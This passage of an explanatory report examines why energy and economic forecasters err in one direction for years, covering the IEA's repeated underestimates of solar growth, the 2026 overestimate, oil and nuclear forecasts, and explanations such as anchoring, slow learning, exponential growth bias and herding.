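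Oil & Gas Journal's *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism* describes how forecasters repeatedly moved the predicted peak in oil production to a later date and a higher level. One year, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, reported that "The Peak Recedes Again." According to the article, forecasters erred because they treated the remaining oil as a fixed quantity, although companies keep learning how to find and extract more.

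Forecasts of peak oil production are stronger evidence of bias than the price record. Forecasters could see that earlier predicted peaks had not arrived, and they revised their forecasts, but the new ones were still too low. They also had a reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction, because discoveries and better technology can only add to what known fields produce.

Even so, the run of pessimistic forecasts ended. *Rethinking Supply Curves* (Lynch, 2014) dates the pessimism to 1979–1998 and says that the optimists who prevailed afterward were also wrong. By 2007 the IEA was acknowledging overestimates. Resilience's *Decline Rates and Non-OPEC Supply* (2007) reports that the agency had been cutting its initial estimates of growth in non-OPEC supply by an average of 350,000 barrels a day each year.

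EIA has both overestimated and underestimated US oil production, which is part of the non-OPEC total. Its 2004 edition projected 2.23 billion barrels for 2008, but producers pumped 1.83 billion. Its 2010 edition projected 2.2 billion for 2019, about half of the actual 4.5 billion. Between 2010 and 2019, companies learned to extract oil cheaply from dense rock by drilling horizontally and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that even its projections that assumed more oil in the ground and faster technological progress underestimated the growth.

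## Why did energy agencies underestimate solar power for so long?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated the growth of solar power for about two decades. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* describes how the world's energy system could develop over the coming decades. Year after year, the report's main projection showed the world continuing to install solar panels at roughly that year's rate, while the actual rate kept rising.

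Solar capacity is the most power that panels can produce in full sun, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Annual additions are the new capacity installed in a year.

### Flat projections and growing installations

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made this record famous with a chart comparing actual annual solar additions with those the IEA had projected in 13 editions of the Outlook. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), Hoekstra concluded that every edition since 2002 had assumed solar installation "would hardly grow or even contract." Each projection on the chart starts from a higher point than the last and then runs almost level.

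The table sets some later editions against what has happened since.

| Edition | Scenario | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Existing policies continue | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW in total by 2023 |
| 2018 | Existing policies continue | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022 | Net-zero emissions by 2050 | Additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 634 GW added in 2025 |
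| 2025 | Only policies already in force | Additions averaging 540 GW a year to 2035 | 634 GW in 2025, about 547 GW in 2026 |

Evans and Viisainen (2024) found in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the world took only eight years to exceed the IEA's 2015 projection of solar capacity for 2050. About 180 GW existed at the end of 2014, so the projection implied adding an average of about 34 GW a year, after subtracting retired panels. Installers had already added about 40 GW in 2014.

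The 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Additions were then about 100 GW a year, so the IEA was projecting a slight decline over 17 years. Counts of actual additions differ, but by far less than the forecast errors. For 2025, the IEA first reported 605 GW and later 634 GW, while the research firm BloombergNEF puts it at 655 GW.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 in a 2025 journal article, which they summarized in pv magazine. They found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it mostly underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar. The highest solar figure in those editions was 15,500 GW in 2050, in a scenario that works backward from a climate target. Two years later, the IEA's ordinary policy scenario had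 more than 16,000 GW by 2050, according to Evans and Viisainen.

Total energy demand grows slowly, so a projection that continues the recent past will stay close for years. But solar additions grew by about 30% a year between 2018 and 2025. If additions start at 10 GW a year and grow at that rate, after five years they reach 10 × 1.3⁵, or 37 GW a year, while a flat projection still has them at 10 GW. Over the five years, the world installs about 118 GW instead of the projected 50 GW.

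Updating the starting point does not help. If the forecaster starts again at 37 GW and projects another flat line, additions five years later are 138 GW. That is again 3.7 times the projection, and the error has grown from 27 GW to 101 GW. Economists have found no-change forecasts like this one hard to beat for interest rates and oil prices, but they fail for a quantity that grows at a steady rate.

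### The IEA's reply

The IEA says that its *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios, not forecasts. The 2018 edition says it "does not aim to forecast the future," and the 2024 and 2025 editions repeat the point. For most of this period, the main scenario showed what would happen if governments kept their existing policies. If governments then adopted more generous ones, solar would outgrow the projection without any mistake by the IEA.

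Hoekstra told pv magazine USA that this defense works only if governments added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. In an opinion piece, the writer who interviewed him adds that almost every edition's projection was too low from its first year. Governments rarely change policy and get panels installed within a few months, so new policies can explain little of an error that early.

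AEI's *Hits and Misses*, a commentary on the Lopez review, accepts that scenarios are not predictions but argues that they must be plausible to be useful to policymakers. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have asked whether anyone at the IEA expected solar installation to shrink.

The IEA also publishes an annual report that it does call a forecast, *Renewables*, which predicts how much capacity companies and households will install over the next five years or so. These forecasts were too low as well. In October 2018, the IEA expected 575 GW of new solar from 2018 through 2023, according to pv magazine's *IEA low-balls solar growth (again)* (2018). The world had about 400 GW at the end of 2017 and 1,610 GW at the end of 2023, so it added about twice as much as the IEA had forecast.

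Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, tracked the IEA's successive forecasts for 2022 to 2026. The forecasts cover all renewable power, of which solar is the largest part.

| Forecast made in | Renewable capacity added, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW |
| Outcome, with 2026 estimated | More than 2,900 GW |

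The total for actual additions is a conservative sum. Evans and Viisainen give 560 GW for 2023. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA expects additions of 733 GW in 2026, 11% less than in 2025, so the 2025 figure was about 824 GW. Annual additions had set a record every year for two decades, so additions in 2024 must have exceeded the 560 GW of 2023, and additions in 2022 must have exceeded the 280 GW that *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) gives for 2020.

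The IEA attributed its 2022 revision to the energy crisis and the policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine. Those events were a surprise, but the IEA had already raised its forecast by 404 GW the year before. Evans reports that in May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by 25% after only six months.

The main forecast in *Renewables* also leaves out policies that governments have not yet planned, so the IEA publishes an accelerated case that assumes they will adopt more helpful policies. In 2022, the accelerated case had 2,950 GW of additions from 2022 through 2027. The world is likely to pass that total around the end of 2026, a year early, so even the accelerated case was probably too low.

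### Why the lines stayed flat

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared the IEA's solar projections under different policy assumptions. In the IEA's 2018 Outlook, annual installations in 2040 were about 50% higher if governments renewed expiring policies than if they let them lapse. Much stronger climate policy roughly doubled that higher figure. Koomey inferred that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one.

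He found this hard to reconcile with the flat lines. If policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have let it continue, but the IEA forecast that it would stop immediately.

Still, the policy assumption explains part of the error, including its direction. During most of these two decades governments added more support for solar than they withdrew, so a scenario with frozen policies was likely to project too little solar. Recent events in China also show how much policy matters. In June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar and wind farms and made developers compete in auctions. In the first nine months of 2026, solar additions there fell by almost 55% from a year earlier.

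Even a frozen-policy scenario should have included falling costs. According to Koomey, each doubling of the total number of solar panels ever made has cut their cost by 20–25%. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would bring the total to 2,500 GW, a little over two doublings, so panels would cost 40–50% less. A projection of flat annual additions therefore implies that people would buy no more panels each year even as the price fell by that much.

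Some critics thought the IEA was using outdated costs. A solar executive writing in PES, an energy trade magazine, accused it of consistently exaggerating the cost of solar. He had a commercial interest in the argument, but few others who checked the numbers did, and overstated costs would slow solar growth in a model. The underestimates continued even after the cost data improved, though. By 2022 the IEA described large solar farms and onshore wind as the cheapest new sources of power in most countries, yet it still had to raise its solar projection for 2050 by about 30% between the 2023 and 2024 editions.

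Limits built into the IEA's computer model are another possible cause. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so modelers often cap the share of electricity that can come from sun and wind. Koomey and his colleagues had found such caps in the model behind EIA's 1999 *Annual Energy Outlook*, where three layers of caps kept wind power from spreading even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. Koomey thought the IEA's model might contain similar caps. But a cap on solar's share should take effect only once that share is large, and the IEA's projections went flat in their first year, when solar supplied a few percent of the world's electricity. Hoekstra said the IEA would not let outsiders see how the model worked, so they could not check whether it contained such caps.

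The IEA also underestimated storage, which can absorb midday solar power. Lopez and his co-authors say that its model seems to include large grid batteries but leave out batteries in homes and cars. The IEA's projections for the batteries it did count were also too low. Its 2022 edition projected 1,296 GW of battery storage by 2050, but its 2024 edition projected 1,630 GW by 2030.

Forecasters without the IEA's model or its rules about policy made similar mistakes. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, BloombergNEF expected in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021. It later raised that to 160 to 209 GW, and acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been either close to the actual figure or well below it. BloombergNEF sells forecasts to investors who want to know what will happen, so it could not defend its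 numbers as a scenario rather than a prediction. These analysts may have found it hard to believe that growth would continue so fast, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias.

The harshest critics blame the IEA's loyalties. The agency began in the 1970s as a group of oil-importing countries. *The IEA and WEO 2019* (Trout, 2019), written for the campaign group Oil Change International, said the agency was providing cover for investment in fossil fuels. The University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000-2020* (UTS, 2020) found a consistent bias toward futures that would disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible.

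The IEA's errors do favor the fossil fuel industry, but BloombergNEF, which had no loyalty to that industry, also forecast too little solar. Institutional interest can therefore explain at most why the IEA's forecasts were lower than other forecasters', as they were in 2018. Some US politicians have since attacked the IEA from the other side, because its 2023 World Energy Outlook suggested that demand for each of coal, oil and gas would peak before 2030.

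### The error changes sign in 2026

The IEA's short-range forecasts had become fairly accurate by 2025. In its *Renewables* report that autumn, it predicted that solar additions for the year would approach 600 GW, and it later counted 634 GW.

Forecasts for 2026 were too high. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) lists BloombergNEF's successive figures:

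| Forecast made | World, 2026 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 649 GW | 341 GW |
| August 2026 | 649 GW | about 311 GW |
| October 2026 | 584 GW | 271 GW |
| November 2026 | 556 GW | 243 GW |

If the November estimate is right, the December forecast was 93 GW too high, or about 14% of the forecast. BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase and her colleagues wrote that most analysts had seriously underestimated solar for nearly two decades, but that forecasts proved too optimistic in 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports a similar IEA estimate of 547 GW, which would be the first annual fall in more than ten years.

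China accounted for the entire miss. Between December and November, BloombergNEF cut its forecast for China by 98 GW and raised its forecast for the rest of the world slightly, from 308 to 313 GW. Chase and her colleagues describe a wider problem, in which grids in major markets cannot use all the solar power that panels produce at midday, prices collapse and governments slow construction. The world may be heading that way, but the numbers for 2026 mainly reflect China's change of policy.

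Assuming that the IEA's flat forecasts were still too low would have led to a large overestimate for 2026. Another year of 30% growth would have brought additions to about 824 GW, some 270 GW more than the world is likely to install. In the IEA's 2025 Outlook, the scenario that included only policies already in force kept additions near their 2024 level because fitting more solar into the grid is difficult, pv magazine reports. Additions in that scenario averaged 540 GW a year through 2035, very close to the current estimate for 2026. In the scenario that also counted policies governments had firmly developed, the average was about 650 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

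The IEA has also stopped raising its forecasts. Its *Renewables* report predicted 3.6 terawatts of new solar for 2025–2030 and, a year later, the same amount for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The main scenarios in its 2026 Outlook changed little from the year before, according to the Carbon Brief article *IEA* (Evans 2026). Policy now often lowers the forecasts. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of US solar growth to 2030 by almost 40% (PV Tech 2025, *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*).

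The IEA expects additions of 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, almost exactly what each counted for 2025. Both are again projecting almost no net growth over five years. This time falling prices and unused power are already slowing construction, whereas the IEA's earlier projections leveled off while installation was accelerating. Lopez and his colleagues, who criticized the agencies' forecasts, expected the world to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, and possibly 3,000 GW a year during the 2030s.

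### Nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen

Forecasts for some other energy technologies have been far too high. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected that the world might have as much as 4,450 GW of nuclear power by 2000, but it had about 350 GW. US officials in the early 1970s spoke of 1,000 reactors by the end of the century, and the country had 104. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock than planners had assumed, and reactors took longer to build and cost more than expected. The Sydney review found that the IEA's Outlooks for 2000–2020 were still too optimistic about nuclear power.

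Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and storing it underground. In 2009 the IEA published a plan that called for 100 large projects by 2020, but about two dozen were running by then. The plan described what a climate target would require, so the IEA could defend it the same way as its solar scenarios, although this time the number was too high.

Companies can make hydrogen fuel from water with renewable electricity. Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tracked announced projects of this kind and found that developers had finished only about 7% of the capacity due in 2023 on schedule.

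One proposed explanation is the small size of solar panels. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Charlie Wilson and colleagues found that energy technologies that come in small units, such as solar panels, tended to spread faster, fall in cost faster and carry less risk for investors than those that come in large units, such as nuclear plants. A gigawatt of solar power takes about two million panels, compared with one nuclear reactor. A panel factory can try out an improvement within months, but a reactor builder may wait ten years to learn whether a new design works. Builders also have to adapt large projects to each site, so they repeat less of their work.

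On this account, forecasters underestimate small technologies because they overlook how quickly repetition lowers their cost, and overestimate large ones because they trust the sponsors' budgets and schedules. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, who collects data on large projects, found that nuclear plants cost more than twice their budgets on average, while solar projects went over budget by about 1%.

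As with the traffic chart, people chose these examples after seeing how they turned out. Some small technologies have also fallen short of expectations. The US government wanted a million electric cars on American roads by 2015, but drivers had bought only about 400,000 by then. Hydrogen cars have sold far worse than their makers hoped.

The figures also come from different kinds of source. The low solar numbers came from a model that held policy fixed, whereas the high numbers for carbon capture and hydrogen were a target and a set of company announcements. Targets and announcements tend to be optimistic whatever the size of the technology. The fairest comparison uses a single forecaster. The IEA's Outlooks from 2000 to 2020 projected too much nuclear power and too little solar, which fits the proposal, but this compares only two technologies.

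## What makes forecasters repeat the same error?

Forecasters of interest rates, oil prices and solar power have each erred in one direction for years at a time. Economists and psychologists have proposed that this could come from errors of reasoning, sensible responses to limited information, or the rewards that forecasters face.

A full explanation has to cover both why forecasts err to one side and why the error continues after forecasters have seen their earlier misses. Many popular explanations cover only one.

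### Slow learning about what is normal

Forecasters with a mean-reversion prior start out expecting a quantity to return to a normal level. If that level has changed, their forecasts will lean toward the old one until they notice the change, which can take a long time.

Suppose an interest rate stays at 2% for twenty years, but a forecaster starts out believing that its normal level is 5%. Each year the forecaster expects a quarter of the gap to close by the following year. Each year the forecaster also moves the believed norm a tenth of the way toward the actual rate:

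forecast for next year = rate + 0.25 × (norm − rate)

new norm = norm − 0.10 × (norm − rate)

| Year | Believed norm | Forecast for next year | Error | Error five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.75% | −0.75 | −2.29 |
| 5 | 3.97% | 2.49% | −0.49 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 3.16% | 2.29% | −0.29 | −0.89 |
| 20 | 2.41% | 2.10% | −0.10 | −0.31 |

The forecaster learns from every miss and still errs in the same direction for twenty years. The error shrinks by a tenth each year, so it halves in six to seven years. It is about three times as large in five-year forecasts as in one-year forecasts, because the forecaster expects about 76% of the gap to close in five years. The assumed pull toward normal is realistic, since Reitz and colleagues estimated that oil price forecasters expected about 5% of the gap to close each quarter, or about 19% a year.

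Faster learning would have helped here, but it can make forecasts worse when a change is temporary, and nobody can know that while the change is happening. Suppose the rate had dropped to 2% because of a recession and returned to 5% after three years. A forecaster who moved the norm halfway toward the rate each year would by then put the norm at 2.4% and forecast 4.3% for the following year. The slow learner would forecast 4.8%.

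Farmer and colleagues built a fuller model, in which forecasters make the best possible use of the data and still err one way for decades. These forecasters believe that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills has two parts, which they cannot observe separately:

rate = long-run level + temporary deviation

long-run level = last quarter's long-run level + permanent shock

temporary deviation = ρ × last quarter's deviation + temporary shock

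The number ρ is the share of a deviation from the long-run level that survives from one quarter to the next, and γ is the share of the shocks' variance that comes from permanent shocks. To forecast the rate h quarters ahead, the forecasters add ρ^h times the current deviation to the long-run level, so the forecast moves back toward that level. They don't know ρ or γ, so they start in 1951 with a range of beliefs about both and update them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

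Farmer and colleagues searched for the 1951 beliefs that best reproduced the errors of real forecasters. Under those beliefs, ρ averages 0.76, so half of any deviation disappears in about eight months, and only about 9% of the variance is permanent. Simulated forecasters who started with these beliefs overestimated the bill rate from 1981 to 2019 by an average of 0.15 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.51 points four quarters ahead, compared with 0.18 and 0.70 for real forecasters.

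The simulated forecasters underestimated how long changes in interest rates would last. As a result, their estimates of the long-run level were too low while rates were rising in the 1960s and 1970s, and too high when rates fell after the early 1980s. The same belief can therefore cause errors in either direction, depending on whether the quantity is rising or falling.

To see how fast such forecasters learn, Farmer and colleagues generated 500 artificial interest rate histories, each almost 70 years long, with ρ set to 0.95 and γ to 0.3. Forecasters whose initial estimates were well below these values still had estimates well below them at the end. When a rate stays away from its old level for years, it is hard to tell from quarterly data whether the deviation is fading very slowly or the long-run level has moved. Forecasters whose initial beliefs centered on the true values made almost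 no systematic errors on average. Those who initially thought changes last longer than they do overreacted to news, and their errors tended to alternate in sign.

Forecasters learn much faster when a quantity's swings are short or repeat regularly, as the weather's do over a year. Errors lasting decades are therefore most likely for quantities that drift slowly and have no stable level to return to.

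Other evidence suggests that forecasters do learn about the long run in roughly this way. In the model that Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Term Structure of Expectations*, forecasters revise the believed norm after every surprise:

new norm = old norm + k × (outcome − forecast)

Here k is a small fraction. In surveys, professional forecasters who had recently underestimated a variable tended to raise their long-run forecasts. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, also found that individual forecasters change their long-run views over time and forecast several variables jointly.

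One objection to Farmer and colleagues' result is that they chose the 1951 beliefs to fit the errors, so a good fit is less impressive than it looks. They reply that the beliefs were reasonable, since British long-term government bonds had never yielded more than 6% from 1727 until the start of their data. Vaguer initial beliefs would not have produced better forecasts. With either set of beliefs, the typical error, averaged over horizons, was about 3% smaller than the real panel's.

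A more serious objection is that learning may not explain long-horizon forecasts. Crump, Eusepi and Moench argue in *Is There Hope for the Expectations Hypothesis?* (2024) that a model cannot match what forecasters expect using only past interest rates, and must also include forecasts of growth and inflation. They also found that interest rate forecasts respond too little to news at short horizons but too much at long ones, whereas a slow learner should respond too little at both. Their estimates of forecasters' expectations explain little of the movement in long-term bond yields. Slow learning may therefore explain the one-sided errors in surveys but not those in the bond market.

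Cieslak and Povala found in *Expecting the Fed* that an analyst with hindsight can predict errors in private interest rate forecasts from older data, but they do not regard these errors as obvious mistakes. Forecasts by Federal Reserve staff had similar flaws.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means starting from a salient number and adjusting too little away from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one experiment, they spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

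In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students had five seconds to estimate either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product in reverse order. The median estimate was 512 for the first order and 2,250 for the reverse, but the correct answer is 40,320. Students probably multiplied the first few numbers and raised the result by too little, so both groups guessed far too low.

Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested for anchoring among professionals. They used consensus forecasts of monthly US economic statistics, such as retail sales and consumer confidence, from the early 1990s to 2006. Their model treats a forecast as a weighted average:

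forecast = w × best estimate + (1 − w) × anchor

The anchor is last month's figure or the average of the past three months. If w is less than 1, the error is predictable from the gap between the forecast and the anchor:

expected error = [(1 − w) / w] × (forecast − anchor)

For example, suppose last month's index was 100, the best estimate for this month is 110 and w is 0.6. The forecast is then 106, which is 4 points too low on average. The formula gives the same answer, since (0.4 / 0.6) × 6 = 4.

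Campbell and Sharpe found significant anchoring in eight of ten series. Forecasters put about 40% of the weight on the previous month's figure for consumer confidence and about 20% for retail sales. For retail sales, the gap between the forecast and the previous month's figure explained a quarter of the variance in the errors. The estimates were nearly the same when large misses counted for less.

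These forecasters' average errors were nevertheless close to zero, and in most series a miss in one direction tended to be followed by a miss in the other. Anchoring on the latest value produces persistent errors in the same direction only when the quantity keeps moving in one direction. If the index in the example rose by 10 points every month, the forecast would be 4 points too low every month. Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, found both anchoring and systematic underprediction in survey forecasts of economic statistics. If those statistics tended to rise, anchoring could explain the underprediction.

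A mean-reversion prior fits the same formula. The forecaster in the earlier example who expected 2.75% gave 75% of the weight to the actual rate of 2% and 25% to a norm of 5%. Error records alone cannot show whether a forecaster is reasoning from a belief about the norm or is just attached to a number. Tversky and Kahneman could tell the difference because the number in their experiment came from a wheel and contained no information, unlike last month's retail sales.

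The main objection to Campbell and Sharpe's evidence is that their test can detect anchoring where there is none if analysts use more information than the test assumes. Hess and Orbe (2013) make this argument in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?* and support it by showing that correcting forecasts for the estimated anchoring did not make them more accurate.

Bond traders may know that forecasters anchor on the previous figure. Campbell and Sharpe measured how Treasury yields moved in the minutes around each economic data release, and found that yields responded to the unpredictable part of the forecast error but not to the part predictable from anchoring. They also caution that forecasters may have reasons for staying close to the previous figure, since reputation can matter more to an analyst than average error.

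### Information that reaches forecasts slowly

Forecasts can also lag because people take time to notice news or doubt what it means. Economists call this information rigidity. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed a simple test for it, which regresses the forecast error on the latest revision:

error = a + b × revision

The revision is the latest forecast minus the previous forecast for the same date. If forecasters have used all the available news, b is zero. A positive b means the consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative b means it moved too far.

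Suppose half of forecasters update their forecasts each quarter, and news arrives that should raise an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. After one quarter, half say 3% and half still say 2%, so the consensus is 2.5%. It has risen by 0.5 points and is still 0.5 points too low, so b is 1. In general, if a share s of forecasters does not update in a given quarter, b equals s / (1 − s).

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied this test to 22 series of US forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) and the Blue Chip panel. For the consensus, b was positive in 17 series, and significantly so in nine, which indicates that the consensus typically underreacted to news. But when the test used individual forecasters' own errors and revisions, b was negative in 14 series, and significantly so in eight, which indicates that individuals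 typically overreacted.

These two results are compatible because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Suppose inflation is going to rise by 1 point, and each forecaster has a noisy estimate of the rise that is right on average. Suppose also that, because of the noise, each should revise their forecast by only 0.4 times their estimate, but they overreact and revise by 0.6 times. A forecaster whose estimate is 2 points will raise the forecast by 1.2 points, when 0.8 would have been a better guess. But the average estimate is 1 point, so the consensus rises by only 0.6 points and is 0.4 points too low. This happens because each forecaster allows for noise that would mostly cancel out if they pooled their evidence.

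Bordalo and colleagues explain individual forecasters' overreaction with diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people exaggerate the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters react about 50% more strongly than they should. The theory does not fit every series, since individual forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

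Some versions of information rigidity do not fit the data. For GDP price inflation, the consensus b was 1.41. If this came from forecasters failing to update, about 59% would have to leave their forecasts unchanged each quarter, but only about 5% did. More plausibly, everyone updates, but cautiously, because the evidence is noisy. Farmer and colleagues doubt even this explanation for interest rates, because professionals read the news every day and can observe the current rate exactly. In their model, forecasters who learn slowly produce a positive b even when the data contain no noise.

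Information rigidity also does not last long enough to explain decades of one-sided errors. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated that after an economic shock, the consensus error halves in about six months to a year. One-sided errors could continue for decades only if the news kept being surprising in the same direction.

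The ten-year Treasury yield is a good test of whether a slow response to news explains one-sided errors, because its forecasters erred in one direction for a long time. Bordalo and colleagues found that the SPF consensus three quarters ahead was too high by an average of 0.49 percentage points from 1992 to 2016. But b was −0.02, so the forecasters' revisions did not predict their next error, and something other than a slow response to news kept the forecasts too high. Bordalo and colleagues think that forecasters had only partly adjusted to the downward trend in rates.

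### Exponential growth bias

One possible reason solar forecasts leveled off while installation accelerated is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it increases by a constant percentage.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) tested how well people extrapolate exponential growth. Participants saw a rising series, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and estimated its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Often two-thirds of the participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger when growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growth processes.

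In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the same bias in surveys of American households. The surveys asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly installments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the debt every month and owes only a little over half of the $1,000 on average. Most people underestimated the rate. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even compared with households of similar income and education.

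Their formula describes the bias with one number, θ. Something that grows at a rate i for t years actually multiplies by (1 + i)^t, but a biased person perceives:

perceived growth = (1 + i)^((1 − θ) × t)

An unbiased forecaster has θ = 0. Suppose a forecaster with θ = 0.3 predicts a quantity that starts at 10 and grows by 30% a year. The table compares the forecast with the outcome.

| Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Shortfall |
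|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 8% |
| 5 | 25 | 37 | 33% |
| 10 | 63 | 138 | 54% |

Exponential growth bias makes forecasts fall slightly short one year ahead and further short at longer horizons. Starting each new forecast from the latest figure does not remove the shortfall, just as it did not for the flat solar projections. If the growth rate stays constant, so does the percentage error at each horizon, so this bias need not fade over time as errors from slow learning do.

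These experiments may not apply to professional forecasters, because they tested quick guesses and professionals have spreadsheets. Someone who types 1.3^10 into a computer gets the right answer whatever their intuition. The bias could still lead professionals to cap or reject a projection because it looks too high. This is harder to test, and a forecaster who rejects a steep curve may be right, since exponential growth eventually slows.

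A mean-reversion prior about growth rates would produce similar errors. A forecaster might calculate exponential growth correctly but expect growth of 30% a year to fall back to a more ordinary 5%. To distinguish this from exponential growth bias, an analyst needs to know what growth rate the forecaster assumed. Exponential growth bias makes the forecast lower than that rate implies, while a mean-reversion prior makes the rate itself too low.

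### Reputation and rewards for standing out

Forecasters care about their careers as well as about being right. This can lead them to herd, which means moving their forecasts toward other people's more than the evidence warrants. Herding can be a rational response to how employers judge ability.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives the standard model of herding. Two managers make similar decisions in turn, and neither knows whether they themselves are smart. Smart managers receive useful information, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, while the others receive noise and agree only by chance. An employer who sees two managers agree will therefore think it more likely that both are smart. The second manager may do better to copy the first, even when their own information points the other way. If both turn out to be wrong, the employer may blame bad luck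 that would have fooled anyone.

Other rewards lead forecasters to make different predictions. Suppose ten forecasters compete for a prize, to be split among those who predict growth correctly. Growth will be 1% with probability 20%, 2% with probability 50%, and 3% with probability 30%. If all ten predict 2%, each can expect 5% of the prize. A forecaster who alone switches to 3% has a 30% chance of winning all of it. The forecasters stop switching when two predict 1%, five predict 2% and three predict 3%, since each can then expect 10% of the prize.

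*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, argues that forecasters with the same information make different predictions because being uniquely right brings publicity. It found that, over twenty years of Blue Chip growth forecasts, forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus in the industries where publicity probably mattered most, such as independent forecasting firms. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual, so these forecasters gave up accuracy by departing from it.

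The *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists shows the same pattern. In a 2007 article, Karlyn Mitchell and Douglas Pearce studied the panel's six-month forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates and found that independent economists made more extreme forecasts than the others. None of the economists predicted the direction of change more accurately than chance.

Researchers can test for herding by checking which side of each forecast the outcome falls on. If forecasters shade their predictions toward the consensus, a forecast above the consensus is usually too low and one below it is usually too high. If they exaggerate their differences from it, which economists call anti-herding, the opposite is true. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati developed this test in *Who Herds?* (2006) and found that stock analysts anti-herd when they forecast company earnings. Christian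 Pierdzioch, Jan-Christoph Rülke and Georg Stadtmann found the same among the oil price forecasters that the European Central Bank surveys.

The evidence on herding is mixed. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Jeffrey Fuhrer, which found that SPF panelists who had been far from the consensus tended to revise toward it. SPF forecasts of the ten-year yield also clustered, typically differing from one another by about 0.37 percentage points, while the errors of the consensus varied by about 0.74 points. But panelists who share the same news and the same beliefs about normal rates would cluster like this even if they never looked at each other's forecasts.

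Herding can spread an error and make it last longer, but it does not determine whether the error is positive or negative. Suppose three forecasters privately expect 1%, 2% and 6%, and each moves halfway to the average of 3%. Their forecasts become 2%, 2.5% and 4.5%. The forecasters now look more certain because their forecasts are closer together, but the average is still 3%.

Herding toward an old consensus is different because it slows learning. Suppose each forecaster puts 40% of the weight on their own view and 60% on the last published consensus, which was 5%. News then privately convinces everyone that the right figure is 2%. The next three consensus forecasts are 3.8%, 3.1% and 2.6%, all too high. If the news had convinced them the figure was 8%, the same weights would have produced forecasts of 6.2%, 6.9% and 7.4%, all too low.

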